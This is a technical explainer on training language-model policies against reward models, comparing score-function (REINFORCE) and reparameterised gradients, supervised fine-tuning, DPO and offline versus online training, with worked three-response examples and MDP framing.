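# Reparameterisation versus reinforcement learning for training a policy against a reward model

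## Policies, reward models and the quantity being maximised

Reinforcement learning and reparameterisation are two ways of computing the gradient that trains a language model against a reward model. A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Training raises the average score of the language model's responses. Reinforcement learning needs only the score of each response, whereas reparameterisation also needs the slope of the score, which is how much the score would change if the response changed slightly.

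The best-known setting for this kind of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model stands in for human judges. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The study's labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

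### Tokens, responses and the policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompt, $x$, is the text that a user supplies, and the response, $y$, is the text that the model adds. To produce a response, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these values. A sampling program then draws one token with those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

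The probability of a whole response is therefore a product. If its three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the text before it, the response has probability 0.27. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write this as

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The symbol $\pi$ stands for policy, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each available action a probability. Here the model is the policy, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable.

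Training changes $\theta$ in small steps. A gradient lists, for every weight, the rate at which some quantity rises as that weight rises, and a gradient step adds a small multiple of that list to the weights. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser takes one gradient step. The loop may run for thousands of batches or more. Software normally computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the result to the weights. Backpropagation needs a usable derivative at every operation, and much of the difference between the two methods comes from that requirement.

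### Fitting a reward model to preferences

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's relative judgements of responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. To make the reward model, they removed the last layer, which produces logits, from a 6-billion-parameter language model and trained the network to output a single number instead.

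The link between numbers and preferences is usually the Bradley–Terry model, under which the difference between two scores determines the odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Write $y_w$ for the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the other, and $\phi$ for the reward model's own weights. Fitting then means choosing $\phi$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

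averaged over the collected pairs. The quantity inside the logarithm is the predicted probability of the choice that the labeller actually made. A gap of 0 between the scores predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts 73% for the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the formula to a picture in which each response has a hidden reward and each human judgement adds random noise to it.

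The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the data don't determine the scale's zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The scores are also only estimates of human preference. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 69.6% of preferences for held-out groups of labellers, and 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models fit a noisy target reasonably well. But a policy trained on these scores maximises them even where they are wrong.

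*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists unit tests, mathematical verifiers and rule-based scores as alternatives to a learned reward model. These provide no gradient, whereas a reward model is a neural network and can be differentiated. This is the main reason reparameterisation is an option.

### The objective

The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

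The objective is the expected score of a response sampled from the policy, averaged over prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The policy's weights $\theta$ appear only in the distribution from which $y$ is sampled, not in $r$. The reward model has its own weights, which stay fixed while the policy trains, so it gives the same prompt and response the same score whichever policy produced the response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that, once $x$ and $y$ are given, only the policy's probability term in the usual training objective depends on the policy.

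*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) distinguishes distributional parameters, which shape the distribution that generates the inputs, from structural parameters, which sit inside the function that scores them. Here $\theta$ is distributional and $\phi$ is structural. The reward for a given response does not depend on $\theta$, but $J$ does, because $\theta$ changes how likely each response is. Similarly, a restaurant's average bill can rise without any change in menu prices if diners start ordering more expensive dishes.

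### Three ways for reward to depend on the policy

People who remark that the reward "depends on the policy" may mean any of three things, and the mathematics differs for each.

They may mean that the policy determines which responses receive a score. This dependence, which this report calls selection, is the one in the formula for $J$. It is present in every version of this training, even when the reward model never changes.

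Saying that the reward depends on $\theta$ may mean that its formula contains the policy's own probabilities. This is commonly because of a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model (KL, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence measures how far one distribution is from another). Ouyang and colleagues subtract $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from the reward model's score, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage of training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, its reward falls by about $0.69\beta$. The reward for the same text therefore changes with $\theta$.

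In a less familiar case, the reward depends directly on the policy's parameters. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to grade other models' outputs. Most of the reward is the negative squared error between the correct grade and the policy's average grade, computed from its probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. If the policy splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5 and the correct grade is 5, the average is 4.5 and this part of the reward is $-0.25$. Shifting some probability from 4 to 5 increases the reward, even though the reasoning written before the grade is the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that the standard derivation of the reinforcement learning gradient assumes $\nabla_\theta r=0$, which is false here.

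Or they may mean that developers retrain the reward model on the policy's responses. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labellers compare outputs of the current best policy, and developers use the comparisons to train a new reward model and then train a new policy against it. Most of their comparisons, though, came from earlier, supervised policies. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contains a proof that, when no Bradley–Terry model captures people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on the distribution of responses that people compared, even with unlimited data.

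Selection is always present, but probability terms and retraining are optional. Lambert reports, for example, that many pipelines for reasoning tasks now omit the KL penalty entirely.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt and the policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 2, with no KL penalty and no retraining. Then

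$$J=0.5\times1+0.3\times0+0.2\times2=0.9.$$

Let each response have its own logit $z_i$, with softmax turning the three logits into the three probabilities, and treat those logits as the parameters. Raising $z_i$ a little raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$. Weight those changes by the rewards, add them up, and the result is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-J),$$

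which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give as the exact gradient for this kind of one-shot problem. The difference $r_i-J$ is the response's advantage over the current average.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus J | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.22 |

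The gradient is (0.05, −0.27, 0.22). As a check on the entry for A, raising its logit by 0.1 and recomputing the softmax gives probabilities of 0.525, 0.285 and 0.190, so $J=0.905$. The gain of 0.005 matches 0.1 times 0.05. The three entries sum to zero, consistent with the result in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) that such updates leave the sum of the logits unchanged. Adding 10 to every reward would raise $J$ to 10.9 but leave the gradient unchanged. This is useful because preference data do not determine the zero point of the reward.

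After one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are roughly 0.524, 0.228 and 0.248, and $J$ has risen to about 1.02. Response A still has a reward of 1, but this is now below average, so its entry in the gradient changes from positive to about −0.01. Every reward stayed fixed, so the sign changed only because the probabilities shifted.

A drawback of the factor $p_i$ is that it shrinks the entry for a rare response, even a good one. If C had probability 0.002, with B taking up the difference, the entry for C would be about 0.003, although C would still be the best response by far. Mei and colleagues show that this weakness is unavoidable under softmax: if the best action is rare, the whole gradient can be tiny while the policy is far from optimal. Since this is the exact gradient, a more precise estimate would not help.

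In this example, $J$ is differentiable in the logits even though the responses A, B and C are discrete. Mei and colleagues prove that expected reward is smooth in the logits, so a small enough step along the gradient improves it. Rafailov and colleagues describe the RLHF objective as not differentiable because language is discrete, which is wrong for $J$ if read literally. Drawing a single response does lack a useful derivative, because a slight change in the logits either leaves the draw unchanged or switches it to a different response.

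### From the exact gradient to an estimate

Such a table is too large to fill in for a real model, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. A real policy also computes the probabilities of all responses from shared weights, rather than from a separate logit for each response, so a step that favours one response shifts the probabilities of many others.

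As Lambert explains, practitioners never compute $J$ exactly but estimate it by averaging the rewards of a batch of responses drawn from the current policy. This average does not by itself give a gradient. In the example, three draws might be A, C and A, with rewards 1, 2 and 1. Their average, 1.33, is a plain number with no $\theta$ in it to differentiate. The parameters $\theta$ affected the average only through which responses were drawn, so a method for estimating the gradient has to account for that dependence.

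The score-function method estimates the gradient of the expected reward by multiplying the reward of each sampled response by the gradient of that response's log-probability. The reparameterisation method writes the response as a differentiable function of the policy's parameters $\theta$ and independent random noise, then differentiates the reward through that function.

Mohamed and colleagues class the score-function estimator under "derivatives of measure", since it differentiates the probabilities, and the pathwise derivative under "derivatives of paths", since it differentiates the path from the parameters through the sample to the reward model's score. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) lists "likelihood ratio" and "REINFORCE" as other names for the score-function estimator, and "infinitesimal perturbation analysis" and "stochastic backpropagation" for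 the pathwise derivative, which is the reparameterised gradient. The score-function estimator applies to both discrete and continuous variables, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes, but its estimates can have high variance.

The word "reparameterisation" has a second meaning in this same literature. Rafailov and colleagues use it for rewriting a reward in terms of a policy. They start from the policy that is optimal for a given reward under a KL penalty and solve for the reward, which comes out as

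$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi_r$ is that optimal policy and $Z(x)$ is a term that depends only on the prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses this identity to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert's chapter on reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the verb to something humbler still, the replacement of a positive "strength" in the Bradley–Terry model by the exponential of a score. Both are changes of variable in a formula for rewards. Neither involves a noise variable, and neither sends a derivative through a sampled response.

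## Why training on fixed labelled examples does not solve the problem

In supervised learning, a programmer might train a network to recognise animals by collecting photographs, labelling each one and adjusting the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. This method is convenient because it involves no sampling from the model and ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient. The obvious way of using it to train a policy against a reward model fails, though several variants work better than one might expect.

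### What supervised learning assumes

Supervised learning assumes that the examples come from a distribution that the model's weights do not affect. In image classification, for example, the photographs stay the same however the network classifies them. Supervised learning also assumes that each input comes with a target, the output the model should have given.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model satisfies both assumptions. People write a good response $y^\star$ to each prompt, and training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)$ over the data set. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the gradient of this loss beside the gradient of expected reward:

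$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)\big],$$

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The reward gradient uses a response from the policy instead of a stored file, and it has a factor of $r$ that the supervised gradient lacks. The only other difference is the sign, because one quantity is a loss and the other a reward.

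Training on fixed labelled examples assumes that each input has a known target and that the distribution of examples stays the same. Neither holds when training against a reward model. The reward model scores a response without identifying a better one, so there is no target, and each update to the policy changes the distribution of its responses. A developer can always create a target by sampling a response and training the policy to repeat it, but whether this improves the policy depends on how the developer weights the samples and how long it reuses them.

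### Unweighted samples give no gradient on average

Suppose the developer samples responses from the policy, treats them as labels and applies the cross-entropy loss with no reward in it. For a given prompt, the expected gradient of the log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

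The probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum. That sum is 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero. In the example with responses A, B and C at probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C is sampled 20% of the time, and training on it pushes its logit up by 0.8. The other 80% of the time, training on A or B pushes C's logit down by 0.2, so the average change is exactly zero.

A real batch is finite, so its gradient is rarely zero. The draws A, C and A would raise the probabilities of A and C and lower that of B, but only because A and C happened to be drawn. If the developer kept drawing batches and refitting the probabilities exactly to each one, the probabilities would drift randomly until the policy gave the same response every time. That response would have a 30% chance of being B, the worst of the three.

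*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) uses the same identity to show that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) applies it to SPIN, a method that trains a policy to favour human demonstrations over its own samples. For a simplified version of SPIN's loss, the paper proves that the term containing the policy's own samples averages to zero, so the remaining gradient is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

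### Weighting the samples by reward

Multiplying each sample's log-probability by its reward turns the sum above into $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the gradient of $J$ for that prompt. For the logit of C, a sampled C now contributes $0.2\times2\times0.8=0.32$, a sampled A contributes $-0.5\times1\times0.2=-0.10$, and B contributes nothing because its reward is zero. The total is 0.22, the exact value from the earlier table.

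A supervised loss on fresh samples, weighted by reward, has the score-function gradient (up to sign). This equality holds only at the policy that produced the samples, so the problem comes from continuing to train on them after the policy changes, not from the log-likelihood itself.

Write $p_i^{\text{old}}$ for the probabilities at the time of sampling and $J^{\text{old}}$ for the expected reward then. On fixed samples, the direction that reduces the weighted loss is, for logit $i$,

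$$p_i^{\text{old}}r_i-J^{\text{old}}p_i.$$

At the start, when $p_i=p_i^{\text{old}}$, this equals the true gradient $p_i(r_i-J)$. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the true gradient for A is slightly negative, as the previous section showed, but the gradient computed from the fixed samples is still about $+0.03$, which has the wrong sign.

If the developer trains on the fixed samples until the loss stops falling, the policy settles where the expression is zero, at $p_i=p_i^{\text{old}}r_i/J^{\text{old}}$. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the loss as the cross-entropy between the policy and this distribution, which is the data distribution weighted by reward. If there are enough samples to represent the probabilities exactly, repeated rounds of sampling and fitting give the following.

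| Stage | A | B | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| After one fit | 0.556 | 0 | 0.444 | 1.44 |
| After resampling and refitting | 0.385 | 0 | 0.615 | 1.62 |
| After five rounds | 0.072 | 0 | 0.928 | 1.93 |
| Optimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first fit improves the policy a lot, but further training on the same samples has no effect. At (0.556, 0, 0.444), the fixed-sample loss has zero gradient, while the gradient of $J$ is still $-0.247$ for A and $0.247$ for C. Detecting this gradient requires new samples, since A now makes up more than half of the responses and scores below their average.

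A short calculation shows how much each round gains. Substituting the fitted probabilities into the formula for $J$ gives

$$J^{\text{new}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}[r]}=J^{\text{old}}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{J^{\text{old}}},$$

where the averages and the variance refer to the policy before the fit. With non-negative rewards, then, an exact refit never lowers $J$, and it raises $J$ as long as the policy still gives responses with different scores.

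*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) applies a supervised-style loss to fresh data. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses, and training minimises the squared difference between each response's normalised reward and the normalised log ratio of its probabilities under the policy and a reference model. Wang reports faster convergence and better test accuracy on mathematics problems than with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. This is a single-author preprint, and the comparison needs replication. Still, the method works with an ordinary squared-error loss, provided that the policy keeps supplying new responses.

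### Keeping only the best samples

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the gradient of $J$, but it greatly changes the exact refit. The weights for A, B and C become 11, 10 and 12 instead of 1, 0 and 2, and one fit gives probabilities of 0.505, 0.275 and 0.220. Measured with the original rewards, $J$ rises only from 0.9 to 0.945. Preference data don't determine a reward model's zero point, so the size of the improvement depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

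Negative rewards are worse because the loss falls without limit as the probability of a negatively weighted response approaches zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that this can ruin the model. Its simplest remedy is to remove the negative examples, which makes the objective bounded again. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which connects supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning through reward-weighted regression, restricts rewards to between 0 and 1.

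Another way to avoid the zero-point problem is to rank the samples and keep the best, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. In the running example, if the developer draws two responses from the original policy, keeps the higher-scoring one and fits the policy to many such winners, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36, and $J$ is 1.27. Keeping the best of 16 instead raises $J$ to about 1.97. That nearly solves the problem in one round, but only because C was common to begin with. If C had a probability of 0.002, only about 3% of groups of 16 would contain it.

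When rewards are either right or wrong, keeping the best samples means keeping the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a supervised model produces several answers to each question and training continues on those with the correct result. Correct answers therefore get a weight of 1 and incorrect answers a weight of 0. In the idealised setting of the running example, a single fit would now reach the optimum, because a distribution restricted to correct answers has an expected reward of 1. The usual objection to fixed data is therefore much weaker for 0/1 rewards.

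In practice, one set of weights has to handle thousands of prompts, with a few samples for each. Some prompts have no correct sample, and the fitted policy still makes mistakes on the others, including mistakes that were not in the original samples. This is presumably why developers often repeat the procedure. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* places STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, three methods in which a language model generates its own training data, in this family.

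Selecting training examples from a small pool can achieve very little. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the preferred summary from each pair in a set of human comparisons. The fine-tuned model was not significantly better than the one they started from. This procedure discarded the information in the rejected summaries.

### Direct preference optimisation

Exponentiating the reward also removes the dependence on its zero point, since adding a constant to $r$ multiplies every weight $e^{r/\beta}$ by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A more fundamental reason to use exponential weights is that they give the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, a result that direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds on.

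For one prompt, the objective is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm of this definition and solving for $r$ gives the identity quoted in the previous section. Substituting that expression for $r$ into the objective leaves

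$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) credits this closed form to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Peng et al. (2019).

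In the running example, with the starting policy as the reference and $\beta=1$, the unnormalised weights are $0.5e$, $0.3$ and $0.2e^2$. They sum to $Z=3.14$, so the optimal probabilities are 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471, with $J=1.38$. At $\beta=0.5$ the optimum has $J=1.71$. The optimal policy's $J$ reaches 2 only in the limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, because for any positive $\beta$ the penalty keeps some probability on A and B.

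For a real language model this formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The way out that Rafailov and colleagues found relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that a person prefers one response to another then depends only on how much more likely the optimal policy is than the reference to give each of them. Replacing the optimal policy by a trainable one gives the loss

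$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big].$$

Here $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, often called the implicit reward, and the subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is the same as for fitting a reward model, with $\hat r$ in place of $r_\phi$. In the example at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's implicit rewards are $-0.143$ for A, $-1.143$ for B and $0.857$ for C. These are the true rewards 1, 0 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z=1.143$.

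The DPO loss is an average over a stored set of comparisons. The parameters $\theta$ affect the log-probabilities but not which responses appear, so the data stay fixed, and each comparison is labelled with the winning response. Both assumptions of supervised learning therefore hold again. Supervised learning can be applied to reward maximisation, because a supervised loss can have the same optimum as reinforcement learning when a KL penalty is present and the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences.

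This substitution is the reparameterisation of the reward mentioned in the previous section. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ can express every pattern of preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can. DPO does not use the reparameterised gradient, because the stored tokens are constants in its loss and there is no separate reward model to differentiate.

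DPO's gradient resembles the score-function gradient. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with both gradients scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$. This factor is largest for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. Cai interprets this as REINFORCE with rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ and an extra weight. The algebra is right, but DPO's gradient is not an estimate of $\nabla_\theta J$, because it averages over stored pairs instead of responses sampled from the current policy, as REINFORCE does.

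### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose the data set for the running example contains many comparisons of A with B but none involving C. At $\beta=1$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is about 4.5 times as likely as B, and it does not constrain the probability of C. A policy that never gives C fits the data perfectly and has $J=0.82$, which is lower than at the start. A policy that gives C 90% of the time fits equally well and has $J=1.88$. Training could approach either policy, depending on how the network generalises from A and B.

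*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in a model whose outputs had to follow a strict format. The experiment compared DPO on fixed pairs with GRPO on fresh responses, at four strengths of KL penalty from 0 to 1. When the penalty was weak, the DPO-trained model became unreliable at producing valid output. The paper attributes this to the DPO loss, which can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one becomes less likely faster. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, which receive no supervision. In the GRPO runs, any badly formatted response the policy produced scored $-1$.

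*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO with responses sampled from the current policy and finds that each round can improve coverage, meaning how well the sampled responses represent those a good policy would give. It also proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed by any method that samples only from the starting policy, and this number can be exponentially larger than on-policy DPO needs. The rare version of C illustrates why. C has a probability of 0.002, so it appears about once in 500 samples from the starting policy. Once training has raised its probability to 0.1, it appears about once in 10 samples from the current policy.

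### Controlled comparisons of fixed and fresh data

Training is offline when the responses are collected before it starts, and online when the current policy keeps generating new ones. Early comparisons of the two often changed the algorithm too. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries from DPO (direct preference optimisation, an offline method) beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, an online reinforcement learning method), with GPT-4 as judge. The two methods differ in more than their data, so this result cannot isolate the effect of fresh responses.

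Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a cleaner test at Meta. They began with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they copied the latest weights into the model that generates responses. In the offline runs, all responses came from the starting model. In the fully online runs, they copied the weights at every training step, and in the semi-online runs they did so less often. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. For general instructions, a reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

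| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Math500 is a set of mathematics problems. In AlpacaEval, a judge model, here GPT-4o, compares responses with those of a reference system, and the version in the table corrects for response length. This correction matters because the reward model tended to score long answers higher and the online policies learned to write them.

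Offline training achieved a little over half of the online improvement on mathematics and about a quarter on general instructions. The choice between online DPO and GRPO made much less difference than whether the responses were old or new. The responses did not have to be very new for mathematics. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 even when the weights used to generate responses were updated only every 100 steps, though Lanchantin and colleagues found the same interval too unstable for the instruction task. All of these results come from one starting model.

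Swamy and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison of offline and online training. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using DPO in both conditions with the same human comparisons, starting model and number of gradient steps. In the online condition, the policy produced 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the top and bottom ones. Online training consistently produced better summaries across three random seeds, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without further human data.

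This is puzzling because the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO, so its scores cannot contain any information about human preferences that the comparisons lack. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly, provided that reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and optimisation is exact.

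Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn to judge accurately from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to write well, and online training searches only among policies that score well under such a reward model. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also tested whether online training helps only because it provides more samples, but nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely improved the win rate.

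An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), fits this account. It found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good responses from bad, but worse at generating good ones. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained the performance gap by itself.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap comes from the separate reward model. They trained a "golden" reward model to stand in for human judges, then used it to relabel a public set of dialogue comparisons and to run the final evaluation. Offline DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model won 63.3% of comparisons on average. Three rounds of iterative DPO, with new responses ranked by a reward model fitted to the same data, won 72.7%. A third method, DP3O, generates no new responses. It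 fits a reward model to the stored comparisons and trains the policy partly on that model's predicted probabilities instead of only on the labels. It won 68.0%, so in this setting about half of the apparent advantage of fresh data was available without any fresh data.

### When fixed data are enough

The clearest case of fresh data doing harm comes from the same study, in which Zhang and colleagues reversed a random share of the preference labels and repeated the training.

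| Labels reversed | Offline DPO (%) | Iterative DPO (%) | DP3O (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 54.4 | 59.6 |
| 45% | 37.6 | 11.3 | 39.9 |

With 45% of labels reversed, the comparisons are only slightly better than coin flips, and the reward model fitted to them is poor. Iterative DPO got worse with every round, from 19.3% to 12.8% to 11.3%, because each round used that model's mistaken scores to choose new training pairs. Offline DPO stayed closer to where it started. Real preference data are rarely this noisy, but the result shows that fresh responses help only if their scores are informative.

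Fixed data can also be better than anything the policy currently produces. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that supervised training of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked substantially better on the preferred images from a stored collection than on the generator's own images, mainly because the stored images were of higher quality. The order reversed when training used pairs of images. Online DPO, which uses the generator's own images, beat offline DPO, which uses stored ones, by 3 to 19 percentage points on all five measures. A policy can usefully imitate good examples from any source, but comparisons help it most when they involve outputs it is likely to give.

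Developers may choose fixed data because it is cheaper, even where fresh data would work better. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent that carries out research tasks over many steps, which makes each new response expensive. It generated several attempts at each task once, paired the two best with the two worst, and trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. Semi-online training reduces the cost differently, because all the responses needed between updates of the generating model can be produced in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this saving to matter most for large models, whose responses are more expensive to generate.

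## Prompts as states and responses as actions

Sampling a response, scoring it and updating the policy is a simple case of the general problem of choosing actions that earn rewards. Reinforcement learning describes this problem with a Markov decision process (MDP). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward function and a discount factor.

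At each step, an agent observes the current state and picks an action. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward function gives a numerical reward. Both are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives $k$ steps later multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and at $\gamma=1$ delayed rewards count in full. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

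### The whole response as one action

The simplest way to describe language model training as an MDP is to make the prompt the state and the whole response the action. The reward model supplies the reward, and the episode ends after one step. Since the only reward is immediate, there is no discounting, and the expected return is the expected reward $J$. *CPGD* (2025) calls this a response-level MDP.

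A one-step MDP is also called a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler picks one of several arms and sees what it pays, but never learns what the others would have paid. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before choosing, which here is the prompt. The policy's response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, because prompts come from a fixed training set.

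The bandit is the simpler description, but MDP vocabulary is still useful. The value of a state, $V$, is the expected return from that state. The action-value, $Q$, is the expected return after taking a particular action there, and the advantage is $Q-V$. In the one-step case, $V$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt and $Q$ is $r(x,y)$, so the advantage is the difference $r-J$ from the earlier worked example. Unlike a bandit, an MDP can also describe a series of decisions in which each affects the next.

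### Each token as an action

A token-level MDP treats the choice of each token as a separate action.

| Part of the MDP | Response-level | Token-level |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt | Prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | Whole response | Next token |
| Transition | Episode ends | Append the token to the text |
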